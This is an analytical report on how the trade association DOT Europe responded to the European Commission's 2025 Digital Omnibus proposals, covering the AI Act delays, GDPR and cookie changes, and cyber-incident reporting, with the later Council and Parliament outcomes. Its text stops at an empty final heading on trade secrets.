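# DOT Europe's response to the European Commission's November 2025 Digital Omnibus

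## DOT Europe, the November 2025 proposals and its first reaction

DOT Europe is a Brussels trade association that represents large internet companies, including Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, before the European Union's institutions. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a pair of laws that would change the EU's rules on artificial intelligence, personal data, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents. (An "omnibus" is one law that amends many others.) DOT Europe had campaigned for simpler digital rules since that spring, and it began drafting amendments that November.

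### The association and its means

The association started in 2000 as EDiMA, the European Digital Media Association, and took its present name in 2020. EDiMA had 20 members by its own count when TikTok joined, and the number has hardly changed since. A 2024 DOT Europe press release named 21 members: the technology giants Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft; the social and messaging services TikTok, Snap, X, Discord and Nextdoor; the marketplaces eBay, Etsy and OLX; the travel sites Airbnb and Expedia; the games maker King; the job site Indeed; and Spotify, Yahoo, Mozilla and Dropbox. DOT Europe announced Alibaba as a further member that June, which would make 22. The association's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), doesn't name the members but gives a total of 21 as of 1 April 2026, so at least one company must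 have left.

These companies earn their money in different ways. Meta and Snap rely mainly on advertising, Spotify mostly on subscriptions, and Airbnb and Expedia on bookings. DOT Europe describes itself as a "consensus based organisation", so its public positions are those that such a varied membership can agree on, and these can be quite general. For example, DOT Europe acknowledged in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that its members hold diverse views on age checks for children online. It reached consensus on broad principles such as privacy, affordability and a risk-based approach.

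Constantin Gissler, a former policy manager at Amazon, was Director General when the Commission published the package; DOT Europe's team page still listed him that November. Benjamin Brake succeeded him at the start of 2026. According to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, Brake worked on EU data protection law for the German justice ministry, then represented IBM in Berlin, and later was a director general in the German ministry for digital affairs and transport.

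DOT Europe has a small office. For 2023 it declared lobbying costs of EUR 700,000 to 799,999 and four full-time lobbyists to the EU Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *DOT Europe*, a web page that republishes the entry. For 2025 it reported EUR 740,001 to 750,000 in membership fees and the equivalent of five full-time lobbyists to the Bundestag register. The first amount is spending and the second is income, but they suggest an organisation of about the same size. The German entry also lists zero lobbying expenditure for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with five lobbyists unless the association, which joined that register only in May 2026, counted only money spent on lobbying in Berlin.

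None of this includes what the big member companies spend on their own lobbying. LobbyFacts lists Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and TikTok among the other participants when DOT Europe attended a June 2022 meeting on disinformation with Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market.

### What the Commission proposed

Three existing laws matter most for what follows. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data. It lets a company process such data only on one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the company has weighed against the person's rights. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires consent for most storing or reading of information on a user's device, which is why websites show cookie banners. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI. Among the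 uses it allows, it places the strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a regulated product.

The Digital Omnibus is the seventh package in a wider Commission campaign against red tape. The Commission under Ursula von der Leyen opened the campaign in February 2025 with an omnibus on sustainability rules. *The EU simplification drive continues at pace*, a post for the law firm Freshfields by Pettinger Kearney, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025), lists the fields that followed: investment, agriculture, small and mid-sized companies, defence and chemicals.

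The package also grew out of months of argument over whether to pause or simplify parts of the AI Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the Parliament's in-house research staff. Officials had struggled to turn the Act into technical standards and guidance and to fit it together with other laws, so companies faced duties whose practical meaning nobody had yet spelled out.

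The AI omnibus, COM(2025) 836, would amend the AI Act, mainly by postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. The data omnibus, COM(2025) 837, is much broader. It would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, including the definition of personal data and the rules on cookies. It would also create a single-entry point, one EU-level channel through which a company would report a cyber incident under several laws at once. The Frankfurt School, a German business school, explains in its *Appendix to the position paper* (2026) that the proposal would also merge the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data into the Data Act. The school thought this merger generally useful because the present laws overlap.

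The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *All aboard the Digital Omnibus?* (2025) uses "Digital Omnibus" for the whole package, while the European Economic and Social Committee's *Digital Omnibus* also uses the name for the data omnibus alone. DOT Europe uses the narrower sense in its own report on the year, which affects how one should read its praise.

The European Commission estimated that the package would save about EUR 5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) describes the data omnibus as a set of "technical amendments" that would lower the cost of compliance while keeping the laws' objectives. The EUR 5 billion estimate does not include the value of any protection that people might gain or lose, and civil-society groups object that the package removes some protection.

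### How a proposal becomes law, and where an association can step in

Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind, but the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must both agree to it. A lobby group can try to influence the text at every stage.

The first formal chance to comment is the call for evidence, in which the Commission asks for views before it publishes a draft. The call for the Digital Omnibus ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, it covered data rules, cookies and other tracking technologies, the reporting of cyber incidents, the application of the AI Act and electronic identification. Four weeks is a short time for an association that has to get some twenty companies to agree on a position. Informal contact continues alongside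 the formal procedure. According to DOT Europe's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the head of the data unit at DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, invited the association in September 2025 to contribute to a separate data strategy, and in October the association discussed the coming omnibus with Olivier Micol, a former head of the data protection unit at the justice department.

After publishing a proposal, the Commission takes comments on it and passes them to Parliament and Council. Sources differ on when this comment period closed. *Omnibus Feedback Closes*, a newsletter item from EU Deregulation Alert, gives 29 January 2026, but the Frankfurt School, writing on 9 March, still had until 13 March to comment. The later date seems safer as the final deadline, because the Commission normally extends the period until a proposal is available in all EU languages, and the Frankfurt School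 noted that the texts were then available only in English.

The Parliament does this work in committees. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (2026), a law firm's guide, names the internal market and consumer protection committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) for the AI omnibus. A lead member from each drafts a report, other members table amendments, and the committees vote. The most useful thing a lobbyist can bring to this stage is legal wording that a member can table unchanged.

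The Council works less openly. National officials go through the proposal article by article, and the government holding the six-month presidency writes successive compromise texts until enough member states agree on a Council position. DOT Europe has lobbied a presidency before, during talks on a law against child sexual abuse online. In March 2024 it briefed staff of the Belgian presidency and gave them a proposed amendment, and it says a later compromise text included its suggestions. Since governments decide in the Council, lobbying in national capitals matters too, and DOT Europe's German register entry lists the Digital Omnibus among its four legislative targets.

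Parliament and Council then settle their differences in trilogues, closed negotiations that also include the Commission. Parliament and Council each adopt the agreed text in a final vote. Associations do not take part in trilogues, so they try to influence the negotiators. For example, DOT Europe sent its recommendations to all three institutions during the trilogues on a law about GDPR enforcement procedures.

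### What DOT Europe made of the package

DOT Europe set out its general complaint seven months before the proposals. On 9 April 2025, it and Freshfields presented a legal study, which Freshfields (2025) described as a direct response to von der Leyen's political guidelines and the coming simplification package. DOT Europe's *Streamlining the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025) opens by claiming that the EU has legislated piecemeal, so that digital businesses struggle with "conflicting provisions, duplication of requirements, redundant procedural steps" and too many layers of supervision. According to MLex's *EU digital regulatory framework should be simplified, new study finds* (2025), the study's proposals range from content moderation to data governance.

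The association later reported that the Polish presidency of the Council had taken up several of the recommendations, including a call for guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. That may be right, but it would be difficult to credit the idea to a single study, because a 2025 Council presidency paper on this question lists DOT Europe in a footnote with other industry associations, including Business Europe and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

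There is little record of DOT Europe's first reaction. The 29 September 2025 post by Pettinger Kearney and colleagues about the call for evidence links to a "DOT Europe press release", but the link gives no date or subject and may well lead to the announcement of the April study. Web searches return no DOT Europe statement on the November 2025 proposals, and no submission to the call for evidence or the later round of feedback. In November 2025, the news page on its website had nothing newer than June 2024. By then the association was putting much of its effort into LinkedIn and its newsletters, so it may have published a short reaction there.

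DOT Europe's 2025 annual report, written after Brake had taken over, discusses the proposals in retrospect. In it, the association calls the Digital Omnibus "a landmark package designed to simplify the data framework" and the Commission's first concrete attempt to reform the GDPR "without altering its core principles". This language is warm, and it accepts the Commission's claim that the core principles are unchanged, which is the point critics dispute most. But the passage is in the chapter on data protection and concerns the data omnibus. In another chapter, the association restates the Commission's aims for the AI omnibus, which are lighter burdens, clearer law and deadlines that match the availability of standards, without praise or criticism.

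The copy of the report in the German lobby register is a draft that still contains editing comments. On the page with counts of meetings with officials, a commenter calls the figures "made up", so those counts are best left aside. The policy passages carry no such comment and are consistent with what the association had written before.

DOT Europe had shifted its position on the GDPR. In its comments on the Commission's 2024 evaluation of the law, it had maintained that the GDPR worked well and "does not require revision", and that guidance could deal with any shortcomings. In June 2025 it updated this position to fit the Commission's simplification agenda. In November it began drafting amendments on the definition of personal data, cookie rules and the use of legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI models. However, its first GDPR request in the 2025 report is still "Focus on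 enforcement, not reform".

The two positions fit together awkwardly. The slogan may be left over from the first half of the year, before there was a proposal to amend. Or perhaps the association would have preferred to leave the GDPR unchanged, but decided that once the Commission had reopened it, its members should have a say in the wording. DOT Europe showed no such reluctance about the ePrivacy Directive, which it wanted repealed, whereas the data omnibus only amends it.

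DOT Europe gave a fuller verdict six months after the proposals, in a joint statement of 26 May 2026 available from the Business Software Alliance. That group, CCIA Europe, the Developers Alliance and other associations also signed it. The signatories supported swift approval but warned that "negotiation speed must not come at the expense of quality and ambition". They asked the member states, which had publicly endorsed an ambitious reform, to make sure that the final text was ambitious.

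## The delay to the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, so a law to postpone them had to be in force before that day. Parliament and Council met this deadline six days early. The main source for DOT Europe's requests on the AI omnibus is a statement it signed with 14 other associations in April 2026, after both institutions had accepted the delay.

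### How the Commission wanted to delay the duties

The AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices. AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk. The Annex III duties were to begin in August 2026, according to Euronews (2025). The Annex I duties were to follow in 2027, when the Act would apply in full.

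Companies expected to use technical standards to work out how to comply with the AI Act, but the standards were late. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and a standard can turn that into tests for an engineer to run. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is also legally presumed to comply.

The Commission therefore proposed to tie the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards. *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, explains that the Commission would first have to confirm that standards and other support tools were available. The duties would begin six months later for Annex III systems and 12 months later for Annex I systems. Without that confirmation, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.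 *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, notes that people had expected a blanket one-year delay instead.

Before a company can market software for ranking job applicants, the AI Act requires "rigorous testing, traceability, and human oversight", according to *The Washington Effect*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. Under the original law, the company had to meet these requirements from 2 August 2026. Under the proposal, the date depended on when the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready. Confirmation on 1 March 2027, for example, would have started the duties on 1 September 2027. Without any confirmation, they would have started on 2 December 2027. The adopted law fixes the date at 2 December 2027, which gives the company 16 extra months and a date it can plan around.

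*The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls the proposed delay "calibration, not capitulation", because national authorities still had to hire and train staff and could not have enforced the rules strictly from the first day. That seems right about the Act's structure, which the delay does not change. But 16 months is a long time for job applicants to wait for protections that the EU had already enacted.

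### Who was to blame for the late standards?

The idea of pausing the AI Act, or "stopping the clock", predated the omnibus. On 6 June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told ministers that "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were late (CADE, *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays*). CCIA Europe, another technology association, wanted implementation suspended until the necessary standards were available (Stieffatre, *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*). In early July a group of chief executives asked for a pause that would also cover general-purpose models, such as those used in chatbots.

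The Commission at first refused to delay the AI Act. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Five days later, civil-society groups urged it in an open letter not to change its mind. The letter had 43 signatories, led by the digital rights network EDRi and the European consumer organisation BEUC, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

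The main objection in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) was that parts of industry wanted a pause because of missing standards, when industry was mainly responsible for the delay in writing them. The signatories called this "especially regrettable". Companies send many of the experts who draft these standards in the European standards bodies' committees, so they could benefit from slowing the work if late standards lead to a postponement.

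In October 2025, while Denmark held the Council presidency, its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, made the usual argument for a delay. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* quotes her as saying that companies lacked the right standards and guidelines, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?"

Both sides could be right. A small firm with a recruitment tool may have had no part in drafting the standards, and it still can't follow a standard that nobody has finished. But "can't comply" is too strong, because the standards are voluntary and a company may show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements, although this costs more and leaves it less sure of the result. The objection is also stronger against the Commission's design than against delay in general. With a start date tied to the standards, each month of slow drafting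 would have postponed the duties by another month, up to the final deadline.

### Parliament and Council choose fixed dates

The member states soon dropped the conditional start. In early 2026 Cyprus, which had taken over the Council presidency, put fixed dates into its second compromise text. In comments compiled by the Council, Denmark supported the change but regretted that the text also postponed guidance, especially on the high-risk rules. The positions that the Council and Parliament adopted in March 2026 both set fixed dates, which were the Commission's own final deadlines.

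This removed any advantage from slow drafting, because the duties would now start whether or not the standards were ready. It also meant that companies could again face duties without finished standards at the end of 2027.

### What DOT Europe asked for

DOT Europe's April 2025 study gave the AI Act as an example of duplication but did not ask for a delay. A provider whose high-risk system processes personal data must assess the risks once under the GDPR and again under the AI Act. In Germany it would also answer to two sets of authorities, the data protection regulators and probably the Federal Network Agency. DOT Europe wanted the Commission to issue guidelines exempting a company from assessments under the other laws once it had documented its risks under one. It is hard to see how this could work, because the study describes the guidelines as non-binding, so they could not release a company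 from a legal duty.

Searches turn up no paper by DOT Europe alone on the AI omnibus, and no position, alone or with others, on AI literacy or supervision by the AI Office. The gap on supervision is notable given DOT Europe's membership. The Commission proposed that its AI Office supervise AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. That would put much of what members Google, Meta and Microsoft do with AI under one authority in Brussels. The agreed text keeps the AI Office's role for providers that make both the model and the system, but lists exceptions for national authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

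DOT Europe's known requests come from the joint statement of 10 April 2026, published as BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The other signatories included the Business Software Alliance (BSA), CCIA Europe, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the European car makers' association. The statement was joint, so it shows what DOT Europe was willing to sign but not which points it cared about most. The signatories called the AI omnibus "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed the agreement on fixed dates.

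Their most detailed requests concerned the marking of AI-generated content. RPC's *European Commission publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency* describes two duties under Article 50 of the Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to make the output detectable as artificial, for example with a watermark. Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake, or to write text published on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI was involved. Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed a grace period until 2 February 2027, but only for the marking duty and only for systems already on the market by August 2026.

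The signatories asked for a grace period of 12 months instead of six, and wanted it to cover the disclosure duty and new systems as well. They argued that companies could not know what the duties meant until a code of practice and official guidance were ready. They also urged negotiators to keep at least the Commission's six months, which suggests they already feared the period would be shortened.

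Besides the changes to timing, the associations fully supported Parliament's plan to move all the product laws in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to Section A products, such as machinery and medical devices, on top of each product's own safety law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU is to write its requirements into each sector's own rules over time. The associations argued that the move would avoid duplication while keeping safety standards high. Whether standards stay high depends on how thoroughly and how soon the EU updates each product law.

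The associations also wanted to restore an exemption from registration that the Commission had proposed. Under the original Act, a provider that concludes its system poses no significant risk, despite falling in an Annex III area, must still register it in a public EU database. A recruitment tool that only sorts applications by date might be such a system. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement but still have providers document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. This would save some paperwork but make it harder for outsiders to spot a company that had wrongly classified its product as harmless.

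The signatories also supported a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and asked that the ban match the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices.

That February, DIGITALEUROPE, a large technology association that did not sign, had also wanted more than a delay. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) calls the postponement a "necessary pause" but argues that the Commission's proposal missed the core issue of whether simplification would be real.

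### The law that Parliament and Council adopted

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament adopted the text in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

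| Duty | Original AI Act | Commission proposal | Joint statement, April 2026 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | After confirmation of support, at the latest 2 December 2027 | Fixed date | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | After confirmation of support, at the latest 2 August 2028 | Fixed date | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 12 months' grace | 2 December 2026 |
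| Marking, newer systems | From launch | From launch | Grace period | From launch |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and some texts | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Grace period | 2 August 2026 |

DOT Europe and its co-signatories got the fixed dates, but their statement can't have been the cause, because Parliament and Council had agreed on those before it appeared. The signatories got nothing they asked for on marking, which was still undecided. The grace period was cut from the proposed six months to four. According to the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki, it covers neither new systems nor the disclosure duty.

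The associations' worry about the code of practice proved reasonable. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Providers of existing systems had nearly six months to apply it before the December deadline, which has now passed. A company launching a new image generator on 2 August had less than eight weeks.

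The deal also bans "nudifier" apps, as the associations had wanted in principle. They got a small part of what they asked for on Annex I. The deal exempts machinery but leaves medical technology under both sets of rules, which DIGITALEUROPE called a "missed opportunity", according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). It is less clear what happened to the request on registration.

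For most other high-risk systems, the law mainly changes when the duties apply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act is too strict on high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that the EU had only given itself more time. The company with the recruitment tool will still have to test it, keep records and arrange human oversight, unless the EU amends the Act again before December 2027.

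## Changes to data protection, cookie and incident-reporting rules

The data omnibus has moved more slowly than the AI omnibus and is still not law. The member states agreed on a Council position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament had not adopted its own by early December. The best evidence of what DOT Europe wanted from this law is BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* of 26 May 2026, which DOT Europe signed with 21 other associations.

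### A protest against the Cypriot drafts

The signatory associations directed their complaint at the member states. The Cypriot presidency had circulated a revised Council compromise text on 21 May, which national officials were due to discuss on 27 May. Cyprus had deleted the Commission's main changes to the GDPR and replaced the EU-level single-entry point with national channels. The associations said the Council was "moving in the opposite direction" from simplification and urged governments to take more time.

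The joint statement does not show how DOT Europe ranks its demands. The other signatories ranged from the advertising association IAB Europe to MedTech Europe, which represents makers of medical technology, and some passages probably mattered more to them. One hint of DOT Europe's own priorities is that the amendments it began drafting in November 2025 dealt with personal data, cookies and AI training, all of which reappear in the statement.

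In most of their demands, the signatories defended the Commission's text. On cookies, however, they opposed one of the Commission's ideas outright and wanted to go much further than another.

| Request | Compared with the Commission's proposal | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of personal data | Defends it | Old definition stays, with a new rule on pseudonymised data |
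| Workable conditions for using personal data in AI | Defends it | Legitimate interest confirmed, with safeguards |
| Broader definition of scientific research | Defends it | A "principle-based" definition |
| Lighter breach notification | Defends it | Only high-risk breaches, within 96 hours |
| No centralised cookie consent (Article 88b) | Against it | Article deleted |
| Any GDPR legal basis for cookies (Article 88a) | Goes beyond it | Consent, with six exceptions |
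| EU-level single-entry point | Defends it, and adds common deadlines and forms | National entry points |
| Protection of trade secrets | Asks for adequate protection, without proposing wording | Stronger protection |

### What counts as personal data

The GDPR covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if the company holding the data, or anyone else, could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. The Commission wanted to consider only whether the company itself could in fact identify the person, according to *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, a commentary by the law firm Noerr. The Commission would also have set criteria for this in implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts itself.

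Suppose a hospital pseudonymises 10,000 patient records by replacing the names with codes and keeping the key, then gives the records to a software company for the company's own research. The records remain personal data for the hospital because it can still identify the patients. Under the Commission's wording, they would not be personal data for the software company if it had no realistic way of identifying the patients. The company would then need no legal basis to use the records, and patients could not demand a copy from it.

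The signatories argued that clarifications like this would reduce legal uncertainty while preserving strong safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice gave this position some support in September 2025, when it held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. Noerr also considers the Commission's approach right in principle.

The most authoritative objection came in February 2026, in a joint opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. They opposed the new definition because of its possible effect on pseudonymised data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, referred to the Court's position and warned that the change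 "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". If he is right, the Commission's proposal goes beyond the Court's judgment.

EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) also objects that data usually pass through a chain of companies, and the same dataset could be personal for one of them and not for the next. This would make the law harder to apply uniformly, although the Commission had promised more clarity. It is a good argument against the claim that the rules would be simpler, but the Court's judgment already creates some of the same difficulty.

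The member states sided with the regulators at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported that their first compromise removed the new definition and the Commission's power to set criteria. But according to a presidency note from the Council of the EU, Cyprus then drafted a separate article on pseudonymisation, and in June it added a paragraph on what happens when someone passes pseudonymised data on.

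Ireland, which took over the presidency in July, kept this approach. The Council of the EU's press release on the October position, *Digital rulebook* (2026), presents the result as a simplification of the rules. The Brussels Times' summary of the announcement, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), reports that the definition of personal data stays the same. However, Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) finds that the new article keeps part of the Commission's idea, because pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone.

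The signatories lost the wording they had defended but got much of its effect. In the hospital example, the software company could still fall outside the GDPR. If it passed the records to an insurer that could match them to customers, they would become personal data again. A company that only processed the records on the hospital's behalf would stay under the GDPR throughout. The EDPB, not the Commission, would explain how pseudonymisation has to work in practice.

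Twenty-one civil-society organisations had warned the Council of this outcome in June 2026. Their letter, Check My Ads' *Open letter to the Council of the European Union*, praised the deletions that industry had complained about in May and asked that the deleted proposals not return "through the back door".

### AI training, research and data breaches

Companies that train AI models on personal data already tend to rely on legitimate interest, but whether they may do so is disputed. The Commission's Article 88c would settle the matter in their favour. According to CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026), it would state in the GDPR that AI training can be a legitimate interest, in line with a 2024 EDPB opinion. CCIA Europe, another signatory of the joint statement, wanted further legal certainty. The joint statement is vaguer, with signatories calling for "more workable conditions"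 for AI and warning against restrictive wording that would rule out future uses.

If a social network needed consent to train a chatbot on its users' old posts, it would have to ask each user, and many would refuse or never answer. If it can rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis instead, it may start training once it has weighed its own interest against the users' interests, and users who disagree have to object.

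noyb's *AI* (2026), an article by the Austrian privacy group noyb, attacked an Irish draft of this rule in September as "digital expropriation". The group argued that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in using any personal data for AI. This would include data about people who had never been their customers, and chats or posts from decades ago.

The text that governments adopted a month later seems less extreme. According to Cornelißen, companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, and people would have the right to object whichever legal basis a company used. Training material could contain sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

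But noyb's point about people who were never customers is still persuasive. Someone who doesn't know that a company holds their data is unlikely to object, and removing one person's data from a model after training is difficult.

The signatories also wanted an "innovation-enabling" definition of scientific research. The GDPR gives research more freedom, for instance to reuse data collected for another purpose, but its articles do not define the term. The Commission's definition would include research that supports innovation and also serves a commercial interest, which might cover a technology company's work on a new product. The first Council draft dropped it, as EDRi noted. The October position again includes a definition, which The Brussels Times describes as "principle-based", along with exemptions from certain obligations. How much commercial research would qualify is still unclear.

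DOT Europe's request on data breaches was simpler, and the Council met it. At present, a company must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Commission proposed, and the Council agreed, that companies should report only breaches likely to cause a high risk and should have 96 hours to do so. A shop that sends one customer's order details to another might have to report the mistake today, but would probably not have to under the new rule. This would save shops and regulators time, but regulators would no longer hear about small mistakes that can add up to a pattern.

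### Cookies

The consent rule in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive does not apply to what is necessary to transmit a message or to provide a service the user has requested. Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe* lists the usual complaints about the rule: compliance is expensive, it covers smart devices that nobody had in mind when the EU adopted it, and in some countries different authorities enforce it and the GDPR.

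The Commission proposed to move most of the cookie rule into the GDPR. According to EDRi's *ePrivacy position omnibus* (2026), Article 5(3) would no longer apply where the user is a natural person and the cookie involves personal data. A new Article 88a would apply instead. It would still normally require consent, with a few exceptions, such as security and a website's own visitor statistics. After a refusal, a website would have to wait six months before asking again.

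Article 88b, the more radical idea, would have let people set their choice once, for example in their browser, and required websites to respect the signal. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal was for Article 88a to apply six months after the law's entry into force and Article 88b after 24 months. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer the signal.

The signatories told governments to reject Article 88b, calling it "complex and unfeasible". "Unfeasible" seems too strong, since Firefox, made by DOT Europe member Mozilla, already has a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. A signal that distinguishes between several purposes would be more complicated, but the commercial objection is probably more important. If people could refuse tracking everywhere at once, many would, and companies that depend on advertising would lose income.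 The civil-society groups saw the same feature as "the clearest example of genuine simplification in this file", because it would spare people the banners without removing their choice.

The signatories wanted Article 88a to go further than the Commission had proposed. They asked for cookies to be allowed under any of the GDPR's six legal bases, and for consent not to be required for low-risk uses such as frequency capping, which limits how often a person sees the same advert.

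An advertising company that wants to show each person an advert for running shoes at most three times can store a random number in a cookie on a news reader's device. Whenever the reader opens a page with the company's adverts, the company reads the number, checks how often that browser has displayed the shoe advert, and shows a different one after the third time. This practice, called frequency capping, currently requires consent because the reader doesn't need the cookie to get the article they asked for. The Commission's Article 88a would not have changed this, since frequency capping was not among the exceptions.

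Under the signatories' version, the company could rely on legitimate interest. It would weigh its interest in not wasting adverts against the reader's privacy. It would then set the cookie without asking, though the reader could object afterwards.

To count how often someone has seen an ad across websites, a company has to recognise the same browser on each site. The count itself is fairly harmless, and most people would rather not see the same ad repeatedly, but the company can use the same identifier to record what they look at. This is why the civil-society groups called removing the consent requirement to reduce banners a "false solution". They argued that access to a device without consent had to remain narrow and technically limited. They also wanted to keep the rule in the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the device itself before any tracking begins.

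The Council gave each side part of what it wanted. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that it struck out both articles and left the rule in the ePrivacy Directive. Consent remains the norm, but the Council lists six purposes that do not need it. Two exist today, and the others are technical security, a provider's own anonymous audience measurement, audience measurement for media services, and the measurement of contextual adverts. Contextual adverts are matched to the page rather than the person, such as an advert for shoes beside an article on running. A website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again.

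The effect on frequency capping is less certain. Rijo's summary includes capping cookies among those that need no consent, but Cornelißen's list of the exceptions mentions only the measurement of contextual adverts. Even if the exception covers capping, it excludes data from other websites. The shoe company could limit the advert to three showings per reader on each site, but a reader who visited ten sites might see it 30 times. The company would still need consent to count showings across all the sites.

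The signatories got Article 88b removed, but the consent rule remains, and they did not get the harmonisation they had asked for. Because the rule stays in a directive, each member state would have 24 months to write the changes into its own law, and national versions could differ. However, the Council decided that data protection authorities should enforce the rule, which would end the split between authorities.

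Industry pressure may have helped defeat the browser signal, but many governments had their own reasons to oppose it. Germany and France feared for the European economy, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. In June, 13 member states had wanted to remove the cookie rules from the package, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*.

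### Reporting cyber incidents

If criminals steal an online marketplace's customer database, the company may have to report the theft both to a cybersecurity authority under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general law on network security, and to a data protection authority under the GDPR. NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours, while the GDPR allows 72. A further law, DORA, applies to banks and other financial firms. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* explains that the Commission's single-entry point would follow the principle "report once, share many", passing each report on to every authority entitled to it.

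The signatories defended the plan for a single incident-reporting channel and also asked for common deadlines, forms and definitions across the cybersecurity laws. This request was sensible, because a single channel saves less work if a company must still meet different deadlines and answer different questions.

Several governments objected to the channel itself, which the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA was to run. They considered it too complex and worried about national security, Agence Europe reported. A system that collects reports of weaknesses from across the EU would be an attractive target for attackers. The signatories' statement did not address this risk.

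The Council of the EU chose one entry point per country, with an EU-level information point and some rules on cross-border reports. In written comments to the Council, Denmark regretted that the mandate did not go further in simplifying reporting.

The signatories had argued in May that a national approach "would not meaningfully address compliance burdens", especially for companies active in several countries. That may be less true of DOT Europe's members than of other companies. Both the GDPR and NIS2 usually let a large online platform deal mainly with the authorities of the country where it has its EU headquarters. If that country accepts all reports through one portal, the platform gets much of the benefit of an EU-level channel. A company with separate subsidiaries in many countries would gain less from such a portal.

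### Trade secrets under the Data Act

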